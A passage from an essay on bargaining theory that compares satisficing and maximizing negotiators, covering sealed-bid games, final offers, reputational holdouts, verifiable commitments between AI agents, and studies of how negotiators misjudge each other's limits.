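| 0.05 | 0.10 | 81% | 0.081 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.070 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 36% | 0.054 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.042 |

Small margins reduce the pair's gains only slightly because the deals they rule out were hardly worth making. With margins of 0.05, the two sides miss 19% of the worthwhile deals but lose less than 3% of the gains.

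Although satisficers with margins of 1/8 make the same deals as maximizers, they bluff differently. A maximizing buyer understates its value v by v/3 − 1/12, which rises from 0 when v is 1/4 to 1/4 when v is 1, so the buyers with the most to gain bluff the most. A satisficing buyer understates its value by 1/8 whatever that value is.

Which deals go through depends only on the sum of the two margins. If the buyer has no margin and the seller has one of 1/4, they make the same deals as before, but the seller gains 0.105 on average and the buyer 0.035. A modest satisficer can therefore offset a demanding one, but it gets a smaller share of the gains.

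A fixed margin can also prevent trades that maximizers would make. Suppose the limits range from $0 to $20 instead of from $0 to $100. Maximizers scale down their bluffs and trade whenever the surplus is at least $5. Satisficers who still want $12.50 each need a surplus of $25, but the surplus can't exceed $20, so they never trade. Whether satisficers save deals depends on how large their aspirations are relative to the typical surplus.

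An aspiration can also be a price, as it is for Simon's house seller. Suppose both sides in the uniform game regard 1/2 as a good enough price. The seller asks for 1/2, or for its cost if that is higher, and the buyer bids 1/2, or its value if that is lower. They trade only if the cost is below 1/2 and the value is above it, so half of the worthwhile deals fail. Some of the lost deals are valuable, such as one worth 0.4 between a buyer with a value of 1 and a seller with a cost of 0.6. Each side gains 0.0625 on average, which is less than each gains when both maximize. In this game, modest aspirations save deals if each side measures them from its own limit, but not if both sides set them at the same price.

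### What people do

The sealed-bid game has so many equilibria that theory alone cannot predict how much people will lose in it. Radner and Schotter ran eight experiments on it in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989), and their subjects' bids broadly fitted the linear equilibrium. According to Schmidt and Zultan's *Unilateral Face-to-face Communication in Ultimatum Bargaining*, these subjects captured 92% of the available gains from trade when they were anonymous and over 99% when they could talk face to face. The linear equilibrium captures 84% in the uniform game, so even the anonymous subjects seem to have lost less to bluffing than maximizers would, though chance affects such figures in a small experiment.

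Bids can average close to the linear equilibrium even if no buyer has worked it out. A buyer who assumes that every ask from 0 to 1 is equally likely should bid 2v/3. A buyer who thinks sellers make the same simple assumption about bids expects asks of 1/3 or more, and should bid 2v/3 + 1/9. If a quarter of buyers are the first kind and the rest are the second, the average bid is 2v/3 + 1/12, exactly the equilibrium bid. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, an earlier version of their study, use this mixture to explain why people could appear to play the equilibrium in the uniform game but miss the efficient equilibrium in the study's own game.

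In their experiment, 272 students each played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners. In some sessions, the students knew they had a 25% chance of facing a computer that named its true limit. Costs were 10 or 70 and values were 30 or 90, so a worthwhile deal had a surplus of either 80 or 20. People playing only against people closed 85% of the deals worth 80. As in the uniform game, the smaller deals failed more often. People closed 55% of the deals worth 20 when both limits were high, and 44% when both were low.

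The truthful computers didn't make people bluff more. When some opponents were computers, people chose bids and asks that would have closed 86%, 53% and 44% of these deals if people had met only each other. The overall share of gains captured, including those from the computers' trades, went up. The harmful indirect effect did not appear, but the experiment was not a clean test of it because the subjects were not playing the efficient equilibrium that truthful traders are supposed to disrupt.

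Talking beforehand helps much more reliably. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let buyers and sellers communicate before submitting sealed offers. These pairs captured more of the gains than any equilibrium allows, especially after talking face to face. They used what the paper calls dyadic strategies, settling on a single price that reflected both parties' valuations. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in the same kind of game to study how talk lets people outperform the economic predictions.

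A single price works because it removes the reason to shade the final bid. If the seller is going to ask 0.55, a buyer who bids 0.54 loses the deal, and one who bids 0.56 pays more than necessary. But a buyer may still be tempted to bluff in the conversation beforehand, pretending to have a low limit to bring the agreed price down. If both parties were maximizers, the theorem would cap what they could achieve however long they talked, so pairs who beat the cap must include people who reveal more than a maximizer would.

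A few such people may be enough. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* models a population in which a small fraction of traders always reveal their valuations and say that they are keen to trade. Strategic traders who bluff too hard in the conversation might miss a favourable deal with one of these honest partners. In this model, a few truthful traders can explain why talk raises efficiency above the theoretical limit. Without the conversation, the truthful traders might only have encouraged tougher bids.

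Possajennikov and Saran also gave 32 subjects three minutes to talk face to face before each trade. The pairs captured 88% of the gains, which was more than without talking but less than the full efficiency possible in their game. They closed 94% of the deals worth 80, 79% of the deals worth 20 when both limits were high, and 62% when both were low. Some subjects lied about their limits, which sometimes led to an impasse when a deal was available.

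Outside the laboratory, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied an online marketplace that introduced messages between bargainers. Negotiations there typically succeeded 44% of the time. Messages made the bargainers who used them 8 percentage points more likely to trade, which cut their rate of breakdown by 14%. The effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because people were learning how to use the messages.

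Another approach is to let one side name a price that the other can only accept or refuse. The responder then has no reason to bluff, since its answer can't change the price, but the proposer bluffs harder. In the uniform game, a maximizing seller names a price of (1 + c)/2, and the pair captures 75% of the gains, less than with sealed bids. In early laboratory experiments, however, simultaneous offers did worse in single-stage games than letting either the buyer or the seller go first, according to the review *Efficiency of Alternative Bargaining Procedures*.

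People bluff even when it costs them money. Suppose an outsider pays each side half the gap between the bid and the ask whenever they trade. In effect, the buyer then pays the seller's ask and the seller receives the buyer's bid. Each party's own number affects only whether they trade, so each should write down its true limit. If both do, the outsider pays v − c in each deal. In the uniform game, this averages 1/6 per meeting, which is exactly the shortfall behind the impossibility theorem.

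Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tried this bonus with 40 undergraduates, who each played 50 rounds with random partners. An earlier experiment with the same bonus had produced more agreements but far less honesty than the theory predicts, possibly because the subjects had not understood the payoffs. Parco and Murphy rewrote the instructions to explain that a player's own offer affected their earnings only by determining whether there was a deal, but the students still shaded their bids.

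## Does settling for enough reduce holdouts and brinkmanship?

When one side makes a final offer, the only risk is that the other side refuses it. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100, and the proposer gets nothing if the responder refuses. The responder has an outside option that is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 80. Only the responder knows its value, and it accepts any offer worth at least that much. Since the outside option is never worth more than 80, every refusal wastes a deal that could have made both better off.

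An offer of x succeeds with probability x/80 and leaves the proposer 100 − x. A proposer that maximizes its expected payoff, (100 − x) × x/80, offers 50, which the responder refuses 37.5% of the time. A proposer that wants only 20, and wants to be as sure as possible of getting it, offers 80 and always makes a deal.

| Proposer | Offer | Refusals | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
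|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 50 | 37.5% | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| Content with 20 | 80 | 0% | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Content with 30 | 70 | 12.5% | 26.3 | 30.6 |
| Insists on 60 | 40 | 50% | 30.0 | 10.0 |

The proposer that is content with 30 is refused a third as often as the maximizer and gets 5 less on average. The proposer that insists on 60 does slightly worse than the maximizer and loses half the deals. A proposer with satiable preferences falls between the maximizer and the modest satisficers. With Forethought's utility function and α at 0.02, it offers about 60, and the responder refuses about a quarter of the time.

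These results depend on how the satisficer uses its threshold. One that requires only an average payoff of at least 20 could make any offer from 20 to 80. An offer of 20 fails three times in four, but it still meets the threshold because the proposer keeps 80 when the offer succeeds.

States in a crisis face the same choice. In a model that Fearon used, one state seizes some territory and the other decides whether to fight. A larger grab is more likely to start a war but is worth more if the other state gives way. If the first state can't learn the other's costs of fighting, and its own costs are not too high, its best choice still carries some risk of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off.

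The trade-off disappears if the proposer knows the responder's outside option. If that option is worth 45, a maximizer offers 45, keeps 55 and runs no risk. So modest aspirations prevent refusals here only because the proposer is unsure. Powell argues that some wars have a cause other than such uncertainty. During 1939, Britain became more confident that it understood Hitler's demands, and concluded that it was unwilling to meet them.

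A responder might claim that its outside option is worth 75 to get a better offer. A maximizing proposer has no reason to believe this, because every responder would say the same. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had expected "some blustering" and took little notice. Fearon explains that a costly signal, such as mobilizing troops, can be more convincing, because a state that is less willing to fight might not dare to send it. But such a signal convinces partly by creating a real risk of war, which is brinkmanship. If a proposer offers 80 whatever the responder does, the responder has nothing to gain from sending one.

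### Gambling to reach the threshold

The same concern with reaching a threshold can make a more demanding agent reckless. Suppose an agent cares only about getting at least 60, and can choose between a certain 55 and a 10% chance of 60, otherwise nothing. The agent regards 55 as no better than nothing, so it takes the gamble, which is worth only 6 on average.

Most people would give some weight to the money as well. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, added the overall chances of success and failure to an expected-utility model. They showed that the result is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with a function that jumps at the aspiration. For example, let each unit of money be worth 1, and let reaching 60 be worth an extra J. The agent then prefers a probability p of getting 60 (and otherwise nothing) to a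 certain 55 if

p × (60 + J) > 55

If J is 0, the agent needs a chance of at least 92% to take the gamble. If J is 50, it needs only slightly more than an even chance. It accepts a 10% chance only if J exceeds 490.

An agent like this can be cautious or reckless depending on the offer. Suppose J is positive, a lawsuit will bring in either 50 or 62, and the other side offers to settle for the lawsuit's average value. If the chance of winning 62 is below five-sixths, the offer is less than 60, so the agent goes to court. If the chance is higher, the offer is enough and the agent settles. Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, study such reversals around a threshold. In the pattern they call failure avoidance, an agent takes risks to escape failure when failure is likely, and avoids risk when success is likely. They show that this pattern is compatible with the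 standard axioms of expected utility, so the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

Diminishing returns discourage these gambles. With Forethought's utility function and α set to 0.02, an agent gives up a certain 55 only if its chance of getting 60 is above 95%. This caution may also put the agent at a disadvantage, since a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share in Rasmusen's model of toughness.

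Fearon compared leaders who like risk to compulsive gamblers and doubted that there have been many of them. But an agent with a high threshold can choose war without a general taste for risk. The two parties who each needed $60 out of $100 went to war because no safe division satisfied both.

Powell argues that, because fighting is costly, some agreement is better for both sides even if they like risk. For example, they could toss a coin for the $100. Each party would have the same even chance of reaching $60 as in the war, and together they would save the $40 the war would cost. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still start a war for an even chance of ending up with $80. The agreement therefore works only if something binds the loser to it, and Powell sees this lack of commitment as the real obstacle. Two parties who are content with $45 each can split the money evenly, and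 neither has a reason to fight afterwards.

An unmet aspiration can also keep an agent from settling on a way of bargaining. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analysed a learning rule that scores each option as

share of past tries × (average reward − aspiration)

The agent always picks the option with the highest score. Suppose it has opened mildly in 80% of its past deals, for an average reward of 0.5, and hard in the other 20%, for an average of 0.4. If its aspiration is 0.45, the mild opening scores 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.04 and the hard one scores 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.45) = −0.01, so it keeps opening mildly. If its aspiration is 0.6, the scores are 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.08 and 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.04. The agent then switches to the hard opening, even though it has earned less on average, because it has used that opening less often.

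If the average rewards stay the same, this negotiator will settle into opening hard a third of the time and keep doing so indefinitely. Shinriki and colleagues found that agents keep exploring when their aspiration is out of reach. In their simulations, adjusting the aspiration based on evidence reduced the losses. Animals similarly tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less food than they need, and reliable ones when they expect to get enough.

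### Waiting for the other side to give in

If both sides can keep repeating their demands, they may lose much of the value of a deal to delay. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model two players who each have a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate player always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that large, and rejects anything smaller. Abreu and Gul call this type irrational, but it is also a satisficer with a rigid aspiration. All other players are maximizers, who can copy an obstinate player's demand, hoping the other side will give in.

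Suppose both sides demand 60 out of 100, each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and a deal loses 10% of its value with each month of delay. A maximizer that gives in gets 40, so it loses 4 for each month it waits. If the other side gives in first, the maximizer gets 60, or 20 more. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other side gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a month. In equilibrium, both sides give in at this rate. If one side gave in faster, the other would wait, and if it gave in more slowly, the other would give in at once.

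As time passes without a concession, each side becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. After −ln(0.01)/0.2 months, or about 23, all the maximizers have given in and only obstinate players are left, who never settle with each other. Two maximizers take about two and a half months to settle on average. Each can expect a payoff of only 40, the same as if it had given in immediately, so waiting destroys about 20 of the 100. A 1% chance that the other side will never yield is enough to cause this delay and loss.

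A smaller demand puts a player in a stronger position. In their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain this as a race between the players to convince each other that they are obstinate. If the first player demands 55 instead of 60, the second gets 45 instead of 40 by giving in, so it loses more by waiting. To keep the second player willing to wait, the first must give in at a rate of 30% a month. Each month the first player holds firm is then stronger evidence that it is obstinate. The second player would otherwise lose the race, so it sometimes gives in at the start.

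The following table shows how this works for two maximizers when the second player demands 60 and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate about whatever it demands.

| First player's demand | Chance that the second gives in at once | First player's average payoff | Second player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 40.0 | 40 |
| 55 | 40% | 46.0 | 45 |
| 50 | 60% | 46.0 | 50 |
| 45 | 72% | 43.6 | 55 |

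Even a maximizer would therefore rather demand 50 or 55 than match the other side's 60. In a variant by Kambe, players choose their own demands and then have some chance of becoming stuck with them. They choose demands that add up to exactly the whole pie, and agree immediately. Abreu and Gul also find that the delay disappears as obstinate players become extremely rare. If there are enough different obstinate types to copy, the players then divide the pie according to their patience, and equally patient players get half each.

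Dutta gives another reason for moderation, in a model where backing down from a stated demand lowers a player's payoff. Suppose two players are dividing 100 and backing down lowers a player's payoff by 15. A player facing a demand of 60 still gains by backing down, because it gets 40 − 15 = 25. If it faces a demand of 90, backing down leaves it with 10 − 15 = −5, so it prefers an impasse. The larger demand therefore strengthens the other side's commitment to its own demand.

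Satisficers with modest aspirations avoid delay altogether. If two sides are dividing 100 and each is content with 40, 20 is left over and neither has to give in. A satisficer that lowers its aspiration after repeated refusals, as Simon's sellers do, gives the other side a better deal but ends the standoff. Rigid satisficers with high aspirations cause delay even in negotiations they aren't part of, because maximizers can pretend to be rigid too.

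A player often can't tell whether the other side is refusing a deal because of a high aspiration or a high reservation value. Basak showed that uncertainty about reservation values alone can produce the same contest. Players with high reservation values insist on them, while players with low ones make the same demands for a while before giving in.

Good outside options can remove the reason to pretend to be obstinate. Suppose each side in the earlier example could walk away with 45. A maximizer would never give in to a demand of 60, since the 40 left over is less than 45. Copying an obstinate player would only make the other side walk away, so two maximizers divide the pie as if obstinate players did not exist. Compte and Jehiel proved this in a model where each side has one possible obstinate demand. When Heggedal and colleagues tested it in an experiment, outside options made people copy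 aggressive demands less often, but bargaining did not become more efficient because people walked away too often.

Deadlines can lead maximizers into brinkmanship, where each lets the risk of a breakdown grow in the hope that the other will yield. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), Fanning analysed maximizing players who must agree before a deadline whose exact time they don't know. Many of them make a deal immediately. The rest lose little by waiting for a while, so few agree during this time. Later the danger of missing the deadline rises sharply, and many players give in near the end, but some wait too long and get nothing.

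Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's theory in the laboratory. Subjects chose a demand and then waited for someone to concede, without knowing whether they faced another person or a computer that would never yield. They made the computer's demand more often than subjects who knew they faced a person, which suggests they saw the benefit of seeming obstinate. They also made aggressive demands more often and took longer to settle than the theory predicts. Many others asked for an equal split, and some opened with demands low enough to satisfy the computer.

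### One owner among ten

When a deal needs many people's consent, each of them can hold out. Suppose a developer needs plots of land from ten owners for a project that would create a surplus of 100. If each owner is content with a gain of 8, the owners receive 80 and the developer keeps 20. If each wants 12, their demands total 120 and the project fails, although a gain of 9 each would have left everyone better off. A demand for 12% of the surplus would be very modest in a bargain between two people, but it can block a deal when ten owners each make it.

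Now suppose nine owners are content with 8 each, and the tenth is a maximizer who knows this. The nine need 72 in total, so the maximizer can hold out for almost 28. The project still goes ahead and the other owners get their 8, but the developer loses nearly all of its 20.

With two such maximizers, the project may fail. If each assumes that every other owner wants 8, each demands 28. The other eight owners want 64 in total, so the demands add up to 120, the same as when every owner wanted 12.

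A single maximizer can also ruin the project if it has to guess what the others want. Suppose each of the other nine owners is equally likely to want anything from 6 to 10. The amount left for the maximizer is still 28 on average, but it varies. The maximizer does best by demanding about 23, and the project then fails about 7.5% of the time. If the tenth owner were content with 8, the project would go ahead every time, since the other nine can't want more than 90 in total.

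Holding out becomes even more tempting if the developer buys the plots one at a time. Once it has paid nine owners a total of 72 more than their plots were worth, it can't get that money back, so it would pay the tenth owner up to 100 to complete the project, even if that meant losing money overall. Each maximizing owner therefore wants to be the last to sell, and a developer who foresees this might never start. The developer could avoid the problem by making every purchase conditional on all the others. It would also help if some owners were willing to sell for a gain of 8 whenever the developer asked, provided that the developer could tell who they were.

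The maximizer has power because everyone must agree. If the developer needs only nine of the ten plots, it can buy from the nine modest owners and leave the maximizer with nothing. Ma found a similar effect in majority-vote bargaining, where a player may benefit from seeming less obstinate because more winning coalitions will include it. Fanning and Wolitzky list a workable theory of reputation among many bargainers as an open problem.

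### Bargaining with commitments

Advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't, for example by letting others inspect the procedure they will use to bargain. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how two such agents might divide a contested resource. The agents in the model need not maximize expected utility, so they could be satisficers.

Alice and Bob each choose a program that determines what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice's might demand the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise demand at least 50%. Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. If they lock in incompatible demands, each follows its program's policy for failure, which might be to leave the resource alone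 or to start a conflict.

Before that point, the agents can prepare, make commitments, and open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. They can also commit in stages. An agent might promise early on never to accept less than half and choose the rest of its program later, or it might hand its later decisions to a successor with particular values. Alice might close a channel to show Bob that his committing to a high demand won't influence her, but this is risky because Bob might do the same.

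DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are credible and that the agents have no private information in Fearon's sense. The agents can still clash, because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that their beliefs about each other are accurate or that they reach a Nash equilibrium.

Modest aspirations could affect whether an agent waits to see the other's commitment. Suppose that if Bob looks first, he will find that Alice has claimed 70 and will have to settle for 30. He could instead commit to demanding 60 without looking, which gets him 60 if Alice's program leaves him room. If their demands clash, he loses 50 in the resulting conflict. If he is a risk-neutral maximizer, he commits without looking when the chance of a clash is below 27%. If he is content with 30, he has no reason to take that risk. If he needs 60, looking first is useless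 to him, and he will take the risk even if a clash is very likely.

An agent could also make a modest demand because it doesn't trust its predictions of the other side. Wolitzky studied how much a bargainer can guarantee itself without assuming an equilibrium, if its announced demands have some chance of becoming binding. With a 1% chance, it can guarantee about 18% of the pie against a rational opponent. It does this by first demanding that much and then raising its demand only enough to compensate for delay. With a 10% chance, it can guarantee about 30%.

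Commitments can limit the damage from a clash without making anyone's demands more modest. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two nations that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war in which each loses 50. Each nation keeps its original demands but commits to replacing the war with a less harmful outcome if the other does the same. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, both have a reason to adopt programs that guarantee them at least their worst efficient agreement, which here means giving up the whole territory without a war. This minimum is low, but it rules out outcomes that are worse for both. If both nations were content with 45, their demands would total less than 100 and they would not need this protection.

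DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as commitments, so making an agent want less could be one of its early moves, if the other agent could verify the change. The model leaves out the choices of the people who build the agents, and it covers only two agents at a time, which excludes cases like the ten owners. It treats an agent's demands separately from its policy for a failed negotiation. That policy matters a great deal for an agent with a rigid threshold. If the agent needs 60 and the best available deal gives it 55, it may choose conflict unless its program rules that out.

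## What happens when negotiators misjudge each other's limits?

People can't inspect each other's plans as DiGiovanni's agents might, so they have to infer the other side's limit from what it offers, refuses and accepts. The other side's statements about its limit are poor evidence, and Parco and Murphy discuss a possible innate bias toward misrepresentation. Two mistakes are especially likely when the other side is a satisficer.

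Negotiators sometimes mistake the other side's aspiration for its limit. Suppose the bicycle seller, who could get 40 from the dealer, asks for 55 and turns down the first few lower offers. A buyer who would pay up to 60 might conclude that the seller won't go below 55. The bargaining zone then looks 5 wide, although it is really 20 wide. If they settle at 56, the buyer seems to have kept four-fifths of the surplus but has kept only one-fifth. A buyer who would pay only 52 sees no bargaining zone and leaves. The two lose a surplus of 12, even though the seller might have come down after another refusal or two.

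The other mistake is to take quick acceptance as a sign of a generous limit. *Are You an Overconfident Negotiator?*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, retells how Andrew Carnegie decided in 1901 to sell his steel company and sent J.P. Morgan a price of $480 million. Morgan accepted after one look. Carnegie later wondered aloud whether he could have got $100 million more, and Morgan told him he would have. Morgan was teasing, so this may not have been true. A buyer who considered $480 million good enough would have accepted just as fast with a limit of $490 million as with one of $600 million.

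This second mistake can spoil later deals. Suppose the bicycle seller wants only 2 more than the dealer's 40 and accepts an offer of 46 at once. The buyer assumes that sellers haggle unless an offer beats their limit by at least 10, so he concludes that this seller's limit is 36 or less. When the seller has another bicycle to sell, the buyer offers 36 and refuses to go higher, and they make no deal. A buyer who knew how this seller decides would have concluded only that the limit was 44 or less.

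### Why both sides think they won

*Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (Larrick and Wu, 2007) reports three studies of price negotiations in which negotiators underestimated the bargaining zone and therefore overestimated the share of the surplus they had won.

Each of the studies described in Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007) used between 156 and 266 business students at the University of Chicago. Some played buyers for a motorcycle manufacturer and others played sellers for a parts supplier, and they had 45 minutes to bargain over the price of the parts. The first two studies varied the size of the zone or what each side expected the other's limit to be. The third paid students for estimating that limit accurately.

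On average, the students believed they had captured between 56% and 72% of the surplus. The true average was 50%, because each buyer's and seller's shares add up to the whole. The bias persisted despite the cash incentive, so it was probably not just careless guessing or boasting.

Larrick and Wu call their explanation asymmetric disconfirmation, meaning that bargaining corrects some wrong estimates but not others. Suppose half of all bicycle buyers think the seller's limit is 34 and the other half think it is 46. The true limit is 40, so their estimates are right on average. Buyers who guessed 34 open with that price, are refused, and revise their estimate to about 40. Buyers who guessed 46 open at 46, and nothing the seller does suggests that a lower offer would have worked. The average estimate is now 43, and the average buyer sees a bargaining zone 17 wide instead of 20.

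If every sale closes at 50, each buyer gains 10. Buyers who corrected their estimate believe they got half of the surplus, and the others believe they got 71%. The average is about 61%, within the range that the students reported. Sellers misjudge the buyers' limits in the same way, so each side leaves thinking, on average, that it did better than the other, even though nobody started out biased.

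A satisficing seller makes the problem worse. If the seller has a limit of 40 but refuses anything below 46, the buyers who guessed 34 get refusals until they offer 46. They then revise their estimate to 46 instead of 40, so both groups of buyers reach the same wrong estimate. The seller's responses depend only on whether an offer reaches its aspiration, which is 46 here, so buyers get no evidence about the limit unless the aspiration falls during the negotiation.

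A buyer who knows the lowest price a seller would take may still not know why the seller would take it. Dickinson points out in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* that a cautious bargainer and a pessimistic one can have the same minimum. Suppose a lawsuit will bring in either 100 or nothing, and the plaintiff would settle for as little as 40. The plaintiff might think the odds are even but dislike the risk, or might be indifferent to risk but think the chance of winning is only 40%. Favourable new evidence could raise the pessimist's minimum a lot but barely change that of a cautious plaintiff who had expected it.

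### Which mistake costs more?

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on whether the negotiator can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 60 for a bicycle, the seller's true limit is 40, and the buyer offers exactly what they think that limit is. A buyer who guesses 45 gets the bicycle and gains 15. One who guesses 35 gains nothing if the first offer is final, but gains 20 if they can raise it to 40 after a refusal. When raising the offer is allowed, guessing 35 gains more on average than guessing 45 if the chance that the seller walks out over the first offer is below 25%.

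In one study of price bargaining, most people thought the other side could concede more than it really could, and the more optimistic they were, the better they did. In a second study, the experimenters supplied information that made people's estimates accurate, optimistic or pessimistic, and the optimists again got the most profitable settlements. Neither study found that optimism caused more impasses or harmed the relationship between the two sides.

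These people overestimated the bargaining zone, whereas Larrick and Wu's students underestimated it. Both results can be right if the optimism comes first, because asymmetric disconfirmation then corrects the optimistic estimates but not the pessimistic ones. A negotiator can therefore start out expecting too much from the other side and finish believing there was little left to get.

Larrick and Wu recommend more ambitious first offers and harder bargaining because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risk of driving the other side away. This advice is sensible for one person facing a wide bargaining zone but riskier when the zone is narrow. Breakdowns are more common in bargaining experiments when there is less to divide. In their review *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) suggest that negotiation exercises often have unusually wide zones. They put the width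 at 72% to 100% in one popular exercise, compared with around 5% in car purchases.

A negotiator's confidence in an estimate of the other side's limit can matter as much as whether the estimate is too high or too low. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites evidence that most people overestimate how precise their private information and forecasts are. A car buyer who is certain that the dealer's limit is the invoice price of $32,500 might walk away from $33,000, which could be the lowest price the dealer can accept. A buyer who thinks the limit could be $1,000 higher or lower has a reason to keep negotiating.

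People can also misjudge their own limits. In *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab (2016) found that negotiators with several alternatives put both their own reservation value and the other side's too low, and asked for less than those with a single alternative. According to Schweinsberg and colleagues, a self-serving idea of fairness instead tends to raise a negotiator's reservation value, which shrinks the zone or removes it. In one study, teachers' unions compared their demands with pay in the best-paid districts, while school boards compared their offers with pay in lower-paid ones. If the bicycle seller decides that anything under 52 is unfair and the buyer feels the same about anything over 48, a zone of 20 disappears, although neither side's outside option has changed.

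### What higher aims bring

Negotiators who aim higher generally get more. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, call this a notably consistent finding of earlier research. In their own price-bargaining study, being sociable or agreeable was a disadvantage, mainly for people without high aspirations. High aspirations seem to protect friendly negotiators from giving too much away.

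A negotiator's aspiration is hard to separate from their limit, because someone with a better outside option will usually aim higher too. Thompson (1995), in *The Impact of Minimum Goals and Aspirations on Judgments of Success*, cites an experiment by White and Neale that held both negotiators' minimums constant and gave one of them a higher aspiration. The final settlement favoured that negotiator. In Thompson's own experiment on demands, people with low minimums and high aspirations asked for more than people with high minimums and low aspirations, which is the reverse of what a theory based only on reservation values would predict.

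Cohen (2003), in *The importance of expectations on negotiation results*, likewise found that negotiators' highest hopes influenced the outcome more than their fallback positions did. But when both sides had similarly high hopes, the one who aimed higher did not necessarily win. Cohen's experiments covered only 24 negotiations, too few to measure this precisely.

The idea that aspirations drive bargaining owes much to Siegel and Fouraker's 1960 experiments, in which one buyer faced one seller. In their theory, a tough opening can lower what the other side hopes to get. *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* tested whether the pattern of early concessions also matters. Negotiators made larger initial concessions when the other side's concessions shrank each time than when they stayed the same or grew. This may be because shrinking concessions encourage the first mistake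 described above. A seller who asks for 60, then 54, then 51, then 49.50 seems to be approaching a limit near 48, even if the dealer's offer is still only 40.

Siegel and Fouraker also reported that a buyer and seller who each knew only their own payoffs would still tend toward the quantity of goods that was efficient for both. *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making* argues that flaws in the experiment severely limit how far this result generalizes, and that this prediction of an efficient quantity requires both players to know both sets of payoffs.

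Better prices can also be misleading if researchers count only completed deals. Suppose a seller faces buyers who each insist on a minimum gain between 0 and 16, with all values equally likely, from a surplus of 20. If the buyer's and seller's minimum gains total no more than 20, they trade at a price that splits the remaining surplus evenly; otherwise, there is no deal.

| Seller's aspiration (as a gain) | Impasses | Seller's average gain per deal | Average gain including impasses |
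|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 19% | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 38% | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| 13 | 56% | 14.8 | 6.5 |

If we count only completed deals, the seller should aim as high as possible. If we also count impasses, as zero, the best aspiration is just under 7, and a seller who wants 4 does better than one who wants 10. Schweinsberg and colleagues examined 1,015 negotiation studies and found that 58% did not mention impasses in their results, and about another 10% left them out of the analysis. The evidence that ambition raises prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many deals it prevents. The evidence that does exist suggests that ambition leads to more impasses. Extreme first offers can cause them by offending the other side, and teams reach impasses more often than individuals do, perhaps because members encourage each other to aim higher.

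Negotiators adjust their aspirations during bargaining, but their initial aspirations still affect the later ones. Thompson describes an experiment by Huber and Neale in which people traded in a simulated market with easy, challenging or difficult goals. When they later chose new goals, those who had started with easy goals aimed higher and those who had started with harder ones aimed lower, as Simon would have predicted. But the easy-goal group still chose much easier targets than the difficult-goal group. Likewise, the initial aspiration a designer gives an agent may influence its bargaining for some time, even if the agent later adjusts it with experience.

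People with high aims tend to enjoy their gains less. Thompson asked 206 students to imagine selling a house for $225,000, with a minimum of $150,000. Those who had hoped for $250,000 rated their success at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and those who had hoped for $350,000 rated it at 4.4, a large difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with a sale at $40,000, students with a minimum of $30,000 and an aspiration of $50,000 felt more successful than those with a minimum of $10,000 and an aspiration of $70,000, by about half a standard deviation. The second group had beaten its minimum by three times as much but fallen three times as far short of its aspiration.

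Job search shows a similar pattern. Psychologists measured final-year students' tendency to maximize, then followed them through the search. Students with a strong tendency got starting salaries 20% higher than those with a weak one. But they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search, as they relied more on outside information and dwelt on other options, real or imagined.

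The 20% salary gap doesn't show how much a negotiator would lose by satisficing in a bargain. A student can earn more by considering more employers or choosing a better-paid occupation, without persuading any employer to raise its offer. Turning down one job also doesn't make the next employer less generous. In a bargain over a fixed surplus, however, one side can gain only at the other's expense, and the other side can refuse. The study also compared students who already differed in their tendency to maximize, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

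### Deals that are worse than no deal

Many negotiations outside the laboratory fail. In a survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, 29% of respondents' most recent negotiations had ended without a deal. When asked about their last failed negotiation, respondents said both sides had wanted the impasse in 17% of cases, one side had forced it on the other in 39%, and neither had wanted it in 44%.

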